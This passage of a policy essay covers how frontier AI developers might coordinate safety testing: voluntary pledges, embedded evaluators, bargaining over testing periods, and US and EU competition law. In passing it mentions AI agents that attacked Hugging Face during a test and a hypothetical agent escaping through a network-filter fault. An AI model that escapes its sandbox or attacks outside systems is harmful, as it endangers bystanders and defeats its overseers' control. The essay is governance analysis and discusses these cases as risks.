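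This supports penalties for broken pledges more than it supports leaving everyone else alone. In the model, a careless developer that causes a disaster loses its own winnings but harms no bystanders. The agents that attacked Hugging Face harmed a company that had no part in OpenAI's test. If the model included such harm, the range in which carelessness benefits everybody would shrink and might disappear. The version with pledges also has only two developers. In an earlier version without pledges, adding developers gradually removed the range in which they choose to be careful on their own, which is discouraging for a forum of five.

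### What became of earlier promises

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies accepted eight voluntary commitments drawn up by the White House, including commitments on safety testing, information sharing and security. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for published evidence that each company had met them. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple, which joined last, scored 13 per cent.

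In the scores for information sharing, forum membership was more common than evidence of disclosure. All sixteen companies belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, which counted as joining a forum or similar body. There was evidence that nine shared information with other companies, and seven belonged to a body that shared information about risks. There was evidence of sharing non-public information with the government only for OpenAI and Anthropic.

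These figures measure what companies published by the end of 2024, which may differ from what they did. Most of the commitments didn't require publication, so a company could have kept a promise and still scored zero. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but a firm with good security has reasons to keep quiet about it. The scoring also involved judgement. The two scorers initially agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the team gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them.

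The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the other ten. Membership may have helped, since the Forum publishes guidance on carrying out such commitments. But its members are large firms that build their own advanced models, and some of the commitments hardly applied to the other ten. The study can't show that membership, or even the White House promise, changed what any company did. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report on what they did for each commitment, for example six months later.

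A firm may also abandon a pledge it made alone once keeping it would hurt its competitive position. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Low exposure explains the change well, because a developer with a large lead can pause for a while without being overtaken. But the new policy doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing when rivals are close, which is when Askell and colleagues expect the race to be most harmful.

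Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He thought this agreement would need government support and perhaps antitrust waivers. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

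Anthropic committed to the first step of its plan, giving evaluators employee-like access, without waiting for other developers. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called this a good idea the same day and promised that his company would do it too. Anthropic's move had apparently reassured its closest rival, as the assurance game predicts. But this is poor evidence that either company would slow down if the other did, because letting in evaluators doesn't require a developer to delay anything and, as Holland & Knight points out, needs no coordination between competitors.

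In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Rivals could also distrust a proposal from Amodei, because a common limit on the speed of development tends to preserve the leader's position. Even if he is sincere, as Karpf allows for the sake of argument, they would more easily accept a proposal from a neutral convener.

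The White House accord of 29 September repeated part of the idea on a larger scale. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the rest. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised some of its terms as "police yourselves".

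The accord's main defect for rivals who need reassurance is that it sets no common measure. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the agreement neither creates a government-appointed auditor nor specifies a testing method. Two signatories can therefore hire different auditors, use different tests and both truthfully report that they comply. The signatories have promised to meet regularly on standards, which may eventually fix this.

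### Letting evaluators inside

Anthropic carried out its September promise fairly quickly, announcing on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also explains that some safety information would help criminals or competitors, so the company shows it to evaluators, who then publish their conclusions and whatever evidence they can.

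Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic can't block publication and can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture details. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators have less favourable terms. For example, SecureBio, a non-profit that does narrower reviews of biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

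Inside access matters because a test of the finished model can miss earlier problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose long before release. A dangerous model can also do harm while only the company's own staff are using it, and that risk depends heavily on whether the company monitors all those uses. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it wants to do this kind of work, but its argument about the incident seems right. Other members of a forum would therefore find it hard to verify from outside that a developer is keeping its promise to act on results.

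Some of the arrangements are less independent. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting company that Anthropic pays for the work, and the two already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Rivals have little reason to trust an auditor that would lose other contracts if it annoyed its client.

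In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with METR and three other assessors fell short of what Altman had promised. He praises the choice of assessors and considers the investigations valuable, but says the assessors don't have employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements plausibly do meet those commitments, and hopes the first phase will lead to fuller access.

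By December, the two companies that promised in September to bring in evaluators had both done so, though on different terms. METR now works with both, which helps because an evaluator with equal access to two rivals could tell each whether the other was keeping its word, without either having to open its files to a competitor. METR doesn't have equal access yet. It is harder to judge whether the other four signatories of the accord have kept their promises, because nobody is in charge of checking under the accord.

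By November, Amodei was asking for more than voluntary action. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how far AI may speed up its own development, and pacing of the most advanced models. He still believes that competition spreads good practice. He says that when recruits tell the companies they rejected that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies soon become much more interested in it. That may well happen with practices that attract engineers, but it seems less likely with a practice that would make a company lose its lead. A law would give each developer better assurance that its rivals were making the same sacrifice.

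### Firms that stay out

Some developers reject the premise of a forum and would stay out even if all their rivals joined. They are not in an assurance game, so reassuring them about their rivals is pointless, and the convener should find out whether they would accept something narrower. Meta, for example, refused to sign the European code of practice but signed the White House accord, which lets each company choose its own tests. Outlook India reports that Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but thought companies were more likely to withhold new capabilities from the public than to slow their research.

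A firm's absence from one agreement can also mean very little. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting, yet neither company was among the six signatories. Both had already signed the European code.

Foreign developers raise a different problem, because an agency usually has no authority over a firm that doesn't operate in its country. These developers may also distrust the forum's purpose. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect American dominance. A Chinese developer that believed this would see a promise of common standards as a threat. Governments may be able to cooperate more narrowly, and Amodei welcomes the White House's steps towards an incident hotline with China.

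Open-weight developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run and alter the models. This weakens an agreement on safeguards, because users can remove the safeguards. An agency or a rival can test a published model without asking permission, but the developer can no longer recall it, so the results are useful mainly for deciding what to publish next.

Each firm needs less assurance about the others if the forum can work without all of them. Suppose the invented forum of five works as long as at least three of a developer's four rivals join, with the same payoffs as before. Each rival then has to be only about 61 per cent likely to join, instead of 84 per cent. If one rival has already refused, the other three must each be about 79 per cent likely to join, whereas a forum that needed all five would have failed. A conditional pledge can likewise take effect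 once four developers have signed. A single firm then can't block the pledge, but it can stay out and benefit from the others' restraint.

The number of members a forum needs depends on its work. Two developers are enough for cross-testing, and each benefits from the flaws the other finds, whatever the rest of the industry does. A common test method needs more members to make results comparable, but an agency with legal powers can also apply it to firms that didn't help write it. Incident reports are still useful if one developer withholds its own, although the other members may resent sharing theirs with it.

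Partial membership works worst for promises to delay or withhold a model. If four developers wait and a fifth doesn't, the fifth gains customers and may take the lead, and the public still faces the danger the others were trying to avoid. A non-member does less damage if it is a year behind, because the members can pause for some months and stay ahead. If it is level with them, their promise is unlikely to last unless an agency can make the non-member wait too.

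## Room to negotiate: what can be bargained over in safety testing

Even developers who trust one another to keep promises may find no promise they would all make. Room to negotiate is the set of outcomes that every necessary party prefers to its fallback, meaning what it expects to get without an agreement. If no such outcome exists, a better convener or friendlier meetings won't produce one.

### Fallbacks and walk-away points

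The fallback is usually called the best alternative to a negotiated agreement, or BATNA, a term from Roger Fisher and William Ury's *Getting to Yes* (1981). It is the best a party can do without the other side (CRInfo, 2003), not the result the party hopes for. Fisher and Ury called it "the standard against which any proposed agreement should be measured" (quoted in Wolters Kluwer, *From theory to practice*).

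The fallback determines a party's walk-away point, which Harvard Business School Press's *Negotiation* calls the reservation price. If a buyer can get a similar car elsewhere for $9,000, and the seller has another offer of $8,000, any price between the two leaves both better off. This range is the zone of possible agreement. If the seller's other offer were $9,500, there would be no zone, even if the two were on good terms. Think Insights, a business website, traces the idea of the zone to Howard Raiffa's *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982).

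Parties can reach an agreement without goodwill, although goodwill helps them find terms they can all accept, because people are more willing to reveal their limits to someone they trust. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its models' limits on autonomous weapons. Tom's Hardware reports that by May, Anthropic was suing the government and had also renegotiated its agreement to let the Commerce Department test its models.

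Sebenius's *BATNAs in negotiation* criticises two common readings of Fisher and Ury. One is that a fallback can't itself be a negotiated agreement. The other, which he thinks is more serious, is that a fallback doesn't depend on the other side. Both would mislead a developer in a forum, because its fallback may well be a private deal with the same agency, and the agency can make that fallback better or worse by changing what it offers or threatens.

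### What is open and what is closed

Harter's advice to have several issues to trade is easier to follow than it sounds, because an issue that looks like a yes-or-no question often has several parts. When one commentator said that nobody could negotiate over whether cars should have air bags, Harter replied that the parties could discuss other passive restraints, air bags as an optional extra, or a rule for cars of certain sizes. The question of whether the agency should test a particular model likewise has at least six parts.

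| Open item | What the parties can vary | A possible trade |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of access | Queries only, a version without safeguards, or the model's internals | The developer opens more of the model if testers work on its premises |
| Effort to draw out abilities | Staff hours, tools and number of attempts | The developer hands over its best prompts and the agency needs fewer days |
| Days before release | Length of the test and how finished the model must be | The developer accepts a longer test if the agency promises a reply by a fixed date |
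| Who runs the test | The agency, a rival, an outside evaluator, or the developer with an observer present | The developer refuses a rival but accepts a non-profit |
| Who sees the results | The agency, other members or the public | The agency gets everything and rivals get a summary |
| Cost shares | Computing, staff and experts' fees | Large developers pay for computing and the agency pays the human comparison group |

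Developers have already made concessions on the first item by giving the federal testing center models with weakened safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that the drafters of the testing agreements kept the terms flexible so that testing could change as the models do.

The starting date of a new requirement is also negotiable. Harter noticed that a company may accept an expensive change in return for more time to comply. Dividing costs is harder, because whatever one developer saves, another has to pay. Harter imagined polluters in one city who must share a fixed limit on emissions. They might still prefer to divide it themselves rather than leave that to the EPA or a court. Developers who have to share the cost of a test, or an agency's limited testing time, are in much the same position.

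Other matters usually can't be negotiated. A forum can't agree to less testing than the law requires, although it can agree on how to meet the requirement. Developers won't give rivals their trade secrets, such as a model's architecture or training methods, but they may let an evaluator see some of this material on the developer's computers. The agency can't bargain away its power to make the final decision.

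A convener should find out early which items can't be negotiated, and by whom. Under a US executive order of June 2026, for example, federal agencies use a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify for early government review. The National Security Agency sets the threshold in consultation with other officials, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Developers can discuss how the review works, but they can't decide among themselves which models it covers.

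### An example with testing days

Suppose three developers and an agency must all agree on how many days the agency gets to test each new model before release. The developers would accept at most 30, 21 and 14 days. The agency needs at least 20, because its tests take that long and it thinks rushed results would be worse than none.

| Party | Acceptable number of days | After the third developer drops its own test |
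|---|---|---|
| First developer | 30 or fewer | 30 or fewer |
| Second developer | 21 or fewer | 21 or fewer |
| Third developer | 14 or fewer | 24 or fewer |
| Agency | 20 or more | 20 or more |
| Possible agreement | None | 20 or 21 days |

At first there is no zone of possible agreement, because the third developer will accept at most 14 days and the agency will accept no fewer than 20. Splitting the difference at 17 would leave both worse off than no agreement, even if everyone sincerely wants a deal.

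The convener then learns that the third developer already pays an outside company for a similar test. This developer would accept up to 14 days of delay in exchange for an official test. If the official test could replace the one it pays for, the savings would be worth another 10 days of delay, so it would accept up to 24. The four parties can now agree on 20 or 21 days without any of them becoming more generous. The second developer now sets the upper limit, so further concessions to the third would not raise it.

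The forum could also have gone ahead without the third developer, since the other three parties could all have accepted 20 to 21 days. This is a reason to decide whether a party is necessary before anyone bargains over the number of days.

### The bargaining over 30 days

Negotiators rarely reveal the least they would accept. A May 2026 draft of the US order would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before release. *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026) reports that some developers preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days. President Trump called off the signing on 21 May, saying the order could have been a "blocker". On 2 June he signed a new version with a limit of 30 days, which *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (Hürriyet Daily News) describes as a compromise.

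The order is voluntary and sets 30 days as a ceiling, so it doesn't show that the zone of possible agreement included 30 days or that the developers' real limit was above 14. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the government gets no authority to block a launch. A developer could praise the order, as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all did, and then offer ten days. Outsiders can't tell how much room there was to negotiate until developers reveal how long they actually let the government test.

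Some of the bargaining happened outside the formal talks. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's adviser on AI, reportedly called the president on the morning of the planned signing. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that he had begun to worry the night before that a voluntary review could one day become mandatory, although the draft explicitly ruled out that reading. Ivey Business Journal's *How no deal options can drive great deals* argues that moves like this, which change what happens if there is no deal, can matter more than anything said face to face. Officials had spent weeks on the number of days, but they apparently hadn't settled the fear of a mandatory review, which was the main concern for some of the industry's allies.

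A government outside the talks can also remove an option. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that Britain's AI Security Institute wouldn't get to test the two companies' new models. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cited an 11 October Telegraph report that the Trump administration had withdrawn a request that American developers not share unreleased models with the institute. The timing suggests that the request had some effect, though the developers may have had other reasons too. A British forum that had invited every developer would still have lacked the US government, whose consent it needed.

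### Bargaining before and after the results

Harter's condition that research should not settle the outcome creates a dilemma for a forum. A test is pointless if developers can bargain over whether its result means a model needs more safeguards, but those who expect a bad result may not sign if they have to accept whatever the test finds.

The difficulty is smaller if developers bargain before anyone has results. They can negotiate over the tasks, how much effort goes into drawing out a model's abilities, the threshold, and what happens to a model that crosses it. None of them knows whose model will fail, and the same test will apply to their rivals, so each has some reason to want it to be accurate. Once the results are in, the developer whose model failed has a stake in how they are interpreted.

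The invented virology test from earlier, with its 200 questions and 80 per cent threshold, shows how much damage such arguments can do. Suppose a model answers 164 questions correctly, or 82 per cent. Its developer searches those 164 for ambiguous wording and persuades the forum to delete 21 of them. The model now has 143 correct answers out of 179, or 79.9 per cent, and needs no extra safeguards. Each deletion may have been defensible, but the developer never examined the 36 questions its model got wrong, some of which were probably just as ambiguous.

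Some disputes about findings are still legitimate, because some questions contain errors and testers sometimes make mistakes. Developers can negotiate beforehand how the forum will handle such disputes, without negotiating the scores themselves. For instance, outside virologists could check every question without knowing how the model answered, and the forum would delete any they reject.

Developers sometimes know how their models will score, which weakens this argument. They run their own tests during development, and a firm that knows its next model scores 82 per cent will want a threshold of 85. A forum should therefore set thresholds for models that nobody has trained yet. Even then, a developer may have a fair idea of how its models compare with its rivals'.

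Developers can also accept a test in advance more easily if a bad result would still leave them something to negotiate. Harter gives the example of research into a chemical's health effects, which wouldn't settle how strictly to regulate exposure to it. Likewise, a forum could agree that a model above the threshold needs one of three specified safeguards, and let its developer choose. The safeguards need to be about equally effective, or every developer will choose the weakest.

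### Whether consensus produces the weakest test

If every developer has to agree, the forum can't adopt a stricter test than the most reluctant developer will accept. In the example with testing days, the first two developers would have accepted 20 days, but the third would have kept the forum at 14 if the agency had let it.

Some environmental groups had a similar objection to the National Coal Policy Project. They had just won a law on strip mining and refused to join because, Harter reports, they thought any agreement could only compromise the law's goals. This was reasonable, since they already had the law to fall back on.

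The objection is most convincing when developers have only one issue to bargain over and no agreement means no test. With several issues, a reluctant developer can accept a stricter test in return for something else, as the third developer did. This reduces the problem, but it doesn't help with a developer that only wants to pass the test. Conveners have four other remedies, which address different parts of the problem.

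Joint fact-finding means that the parties choose the questions, experts and method together, and agree to use what the experts find. The parties to the dredging dispute did this with research into eelgrass survival. Developers who disagree about whether a model helps novices in a laboratory could likewise commission one trial together instead of each presenting its own. This removes disagreements about facts, and excuses presented as such disagreements, but it can't help much if everyone accepts the facts and one firm still prefers an easy test.

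The forum also needs experts whom everyone trusts. Harter describes older proposals for a "science court", in which advocates of rival technical views would argue before a panel of experts. Another model is the Food and Drug Administration's use of panels of neutral experts, usually academics, to assess drugs. Their conclusions were only advisory, but Harter reports that the agency had generally acted on them. Neutral panels are probably harder to assemble for AI, because many of the people who know how to test the most capable models work for developers or depend on them for access.

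Fixing thresholds in advance prevents a developer from weakening the test after its model fails. It does not correct a threshold that was too lenient from the start, and may even make it harder to tighten, because developers can say that a change would break the agreement. This is less of a problem if the agency accepts a threshold for only a year at a time.

A forum can also publish its disagreements. When the values of the coal project's participants were too far apart for them to agree, they stated the disagreement and their understanding of the reasons for it. Their task force on air pollution listed four such areas, including how to apply the best available control technology. A testing forum could publish the strictest version that any member supported, along with the objections to it. The agency would then know what members had dropped to reach unanimity. Developers may speak less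 freely if they expect publication, so the forum might have to leave out their names.

The agency could also keep its own reference test, with questions the developers haven't seen, and run it on some of the same models. If a model passes the forum's test and fails the agency's, somebody has to explain why. This seems the strongest of the four remedies because developers would gain less by agreeing on an easy test if they expected the agency to notice and reject it. It is also the most expensive, and an agency that can't afford it has to rely heavily on published disagreements to learn what it is missing.

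### How the law changes the zone

A credible threat of regulation can create a bargaining zone where there was none. Before the third developer could drop its own test, it would accept a delay of at most 14 days, which is what the test is worth to it. If the forum fails, the agency may impose the same test with a 25-day delay, which would leave the developer 11 days worse off than having no test. If the developer puts the chance of that rule at *q*, it expects to lose the equivalent of 11*q* days without an agreement, so it will accept a delay of up to 14 + 11*q* days. It will therefore agree to 20 days if it thinks the rule is more than about 55 per cent likely.

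But a stronger threat also raises what the agency will demand. If the rule is certain, the agency can get 25 days without anybody's consent. It would accept fewer only because an agreement saves it from having to write the rule and defend it in court. If that is worth three days to the agency, the zone runs from 22 to 25 days. The agreement is then close to the rule, and the two sides are mainly dividing the benefit of the saved effort.

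The parties may also disagree about the odds. If the third developer thinks the rule has a 30 per cent chance, it will accept only 17 days, so it cannot reach a deal with an agency that needs 20. Each side then waits for events to prove it right. Something like this happened in the coal project in 1977, when neither side would commit on the issues Congress was debating as it considered changes to the Clean Air Act. After the law passed, there was very little left to discuss, because environmentalists were largely satisfied with it and industry wanted to weaken it significantly.

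American developers faced similar uncertainty in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that an early draft of the order would have made testing mandatory. IT Pro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* reports that in May a group of Republican politicians urged Trump to require government approval of potentially dangerous systems. The order he signed in June states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, which made the threat of compulsion much weaker for developers deciding how many days to offer.

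Developers may nevertheless doubt that they can refuse without consequences. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the order lets officials help choose which companies get early access to new models. He feared that officials could use this power against firms in conflict with the administration. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The testing framework was still unpublished in mid-October, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments.

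Unpredictable pressure can make a firm rule more attractive. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that the proposed vetting system made some people in the industry long for the previous administration's style of regulation. A developer that dislikes surprises might accept more days of testing if it knew the number in advance. A forum could offer a fixed number only if the agency could keep to it.

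Developers may also have a fallback they prefer to a forum. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes a draft order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for makers of the most advanced models. If developers expect such a body to set easier tests, they will concede less to an agency in negotiations.

### How a lead changes the zone

A developer that is far ahead loses little by waiting. Suppose its closest rival will release an equally good model 90 days after the developer's own planned date. A 20-day test still leaves the developer 70 days ahead. If the rival is only 15 days behind and doesn't have to wait, the same test puts the developer five days behind. The developer might accept a 20-day test in the first case and refuse a ten-day test in the second, even if it thinks the danger is the same in both.

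A large lead doesn't always make agreement easier, because the leader may think it needs its rivals less and see no reason to negotiate. Its rivals may support a long test mainly because it would delay the leader first. If the test applies only above some level of ability, a developer whose models are well below that level can accept a test of any length without giving up anything, so its support is weak evidence that the length is reasonable.

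The close race becomes easier to manage if the same test applies to every developer whose model reaches that level. In the example with the 15-day gap, both firms then wait 20 days, so each loses 20 days of sales but the leader stays 15 days ahead. This is a reason for the agency to set a common testing period after hearing from the developers. Another is that rivals who decide among themselves how long to hold back their models may break competition law.

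## Competition law: what rivals may share and agree

A developer doesn't break competition law by deciding on its own to delay a release for an extra month of testing, but five developers that agree to do so together may. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main US law on agreements between competitors, forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff has to prove that there was an agreement, but an unwritten understanding is enough, and good intentions don't make the agreement legal.

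### Agreements that courts condemn and agreements they weigh

Nearly every contract restrains trade a little, so courts read the Act as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. They treat a few kinds of agreement as automatically unreasonable, or illegal "per se". If rivals agree to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, the plaintiff doesn't have to show that the agreement harmed competition, and the court won't consider whether it did any good. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the Supreme Court's explanation that such agreements are very probably anticompetitive.

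Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits. The plaintiff first has to show harm, such as higher prices or worse products. The defendants can then show a benefit, such as a product that none of them could have made alone. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. Defendants usually win these cases, but winning can take years.

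Courts may still apply the more lenient rule of reason to an agreement that limits output if it is a necessary part of a larger joint project. The Supreme Court did so when American universities limited how many football games could appear on television, because teams have to agree on some rules before they can play, but the universities still lost. In a testing forum, a promise to keep the shared questions secret restricts every member, but the test would be useless without it. A promise to delay model releases for 60 days is harder to defend this way, since developers could run the same test without it.

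The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce the law for the federal government. States and private parties can sue too, and successful private plaintiffs get three times their losses. If ten million subscribers each lost $12 of value because of an unlawful delay, the developers would owe them $360 million, three times their combined loss of $120 million, plus legal fees.

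### Why safety is a weak defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers had an ethical rule against competitive bidding, which barred members from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the Society argued that price competition would encourage cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 without deciding whether the prediction was true. It called the argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In the Court's view, Congress had already decided that competition is good for buyers, and judges could not reopen the question for one profession.

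A developer makes almost the same argument if it defends an agreed delay by saying that competition makes AI dangerous. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient because the risks of AI are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who aren't the developer's customers. The second reason seems weak, since the people endangered by an unsafe bridge usually didn't hire the engineer either. The scale of the harm is a better distinction, but a developer can't count on a court accepting it.

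Under the ruling, developers can still defend a forum by arguing that their agreement improves the product or gives buyers information they couldn't otherwise get, but not by arguing that competition is harmful. Comparable test results help customers choose between models, which gives developers a reason to compete on safety.

### Two groups of carmakers

American carmakers began working together on smog in the 1950s, and in 1955 they agreed to share their patents on pollution controls without royalties. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that they had also agreed not to compete, so that none would install a better device before an agreed date. The carmakers had told California that they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models, but after the state approved devices from four outside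 companies in 1964, they fitted controls to the 1966 models.

The carmakers settled that autumn without admitting guilt, so no court ruled on the allegations. The settlement barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and made them license their patents free of charge. For ten years it also barred them from exchanging confidential technical information about the controls, and from sending regulators joint statements on emission standards without permission. These restrictions bound only the firms in the case, but they covered much of what an advisory forum does. If the allegations were true, California learned which controls were feasible only because it could ask other suppliers. That is a good reason for an agency to employ its own testers.

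The European case is closer to safety testing because the carmakers discussed technology, not prices. BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group held regular technical meetings about a system that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. A car with a bigger tank can use more fluid between refills and clean its exhaust more thoroughly. The European Commission found that between 2009 and 2014 the firms agreed on tank sizes and assured one another that none would clean exhaust better than the law required, although all had the technology to do so. In July 2021 it fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the arrangement.

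The Commission also told the firms that it had no concerns about them standardising the opening for filling the tank, discussing quality standards for the fluid, or developing a software platform for dosing it. None of this stopped a firm from building a cleaner car than its rivals. Similarly, AI developers can probably agree on how to measure a safeguard, but they take a serious risk if they agree not to exceed the pass mark.

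EU law forbids agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition, but it sets out more openly than US law how firms can justify one. The agreement has to improve products or promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, go no further than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place. A 2023 regulation automatically exempts many joint research agreements, but those between competitors qualify only if the firms' combined market share is 25 per cent or less. The largest AI developers together probably have more, so they would have to judge for themselves whether their forum was lawful, and defend it if the Commission disagreed. Having an official chair the forum, as the taskforce for the European code does, wouldn't exempt them.

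### Forum activities in order of risk

The table ranks a forum's possible activities by their legal risk in the United States. Courts have not ruled on these activities individually, so the ranking is a judgement based on the cases above and on lawyers' commentary.

| Activity | Risk | What could go wrong | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing test methods | Low | Talk drifts to products and launch plans | A written agenda, a competition lawyer in the room, published methods |
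| Sharing vulnerabilities | Low | Reports reveal customers or unreleased products | A neutral data holder who removes commercial details |
| Cross-testing | Moderate | Testers learn what a rival will sell and when | A separate testing team, reports limited to safety |
| Common thresholds | Moderate to high | The threshold limits sales or shuts out small firms | Freedom to be stricter, open membership, independent release decisions |
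| Agreed release delays | High | A court treats the delay as a limit on output | A legal duty to wait, or an exemption |

Sharing test methods, such as a set of virology questions, is fairly safe because they contain nothing about prices or customers. In his longer paper, Felstead argues that joint work on test protocols, incident reports and cross-testing is unlikely to raise serious concerns, and that a court would probably uphold most of it under the rule of reason. The main risk is that engineers who meet every month will be tempted to ask each other when their next models are due, so a lawyer attends the meetings to stop them from answering.

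A vulnerability report can be useful without commercial details. It might describe how an agent escaped through a fault in a network filter and how to repair the fault, but omit which bank was trying the model. A neutral holder, such as the convener, can receive the full report and pass on only the technical part. Sharing only totals hides less when the group is small. If three developers report a total of 12 escapes, one that had two knows that the other two had ten together.

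Cross-testing is riskier when the model is unreleased, because the testers learn what their company will soon be competing against. OpenAI and Anthropic used released models in their 2025 exchange, and Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, thinks fear of regulators may have been one reason. Testers should therefore not work on competing products or share what they have seen with colleagues who do. They also shouldn't be able to veto the release, because two rivals that could block each other's products would control each other's output.

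The legal risk of a common threshold depends on what developers agree to do when a model crosses it. If they agree only that a score of 80 per cent counts as dangerous, they have agreed on a measurement. Also promising not to sell any model that scores higher is riskier, because it limits output. A promise to add safeguards falls between the two, and the risk is lower if each developer chooses its own safeguards and decides alone when to release.

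Thresholds can also harm outsiders. In the 1980s, American makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, feared competition from plastic. A private association was about to approve plastic conduit in its model electrical code, which many states adopted as law. The steel makers argued that plastic conduit was a fire hazard and recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the antitrust laws applied to what they had done, even though the code routinely became law.

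The steel makers had claimed the protection that US law gives to lobbying. Competitors may jointly ask a government for a rule, even one that would hurt their rivals, and this protection helps an advisory forum when it recommends a threshold to an agency. But the members are much less protected if they start enforcing the threshold among themselves before the agency has decided. Keeping the final decision with the agency therefore helps the developers legally, as well as protecting the public from a weak test.

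### Four ways to pause

An agreed delay is the riskiest item, and how risky it is depends on its design. In 2023, AI governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and stop work on any model that fails. Other developers would hear of the failure and stop work on similar models. All of them would resume once the danger had been investigated and certain safety thresholds had been met. Felstead examines the four versions of this scheme.

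In the first scenario, each developer decides for itself whether to pause under public pressure, which raises little legal concern because there is no agreement. In the second, the developers sign a contract to pause, which a court could condemn without hearing their reasons. In the third, each developer signs separately with the same outside auditor, who tells everyone to stop when any model fails. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one firm's failed test still stops another firm's work. In the fourth, a law requires the pause, and complying with it is not a conspiracy.

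The legal problem gets worse as a pause on releases becomes more reliable. Felstead points out that the commitments, inspections and penalties that reassure rivals also prove that an agreement exists and show its terms. This seems the best argument for leaving release delays to legislation, even if a forum does everything else.

### Routes to certainty

Developers who want more certainty have several options, which protect them against different people.

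| Route | What the developers gain | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The rule of reason for joint research, and single damages if they notify the agencies | Agreements on what to sell and when |
| Business review letter | The Justice Department says whether it currently intends to sue | Suits by states and private plaintiffs |
| Agency guidance, such as the 2014 cybersecurity statement | A general account of what the agencies think is lawful | The same suits, and a change of policy |
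| Statutory exemption | Protection from antitrust claims over the conduct it lists | Anything it doesn't list |

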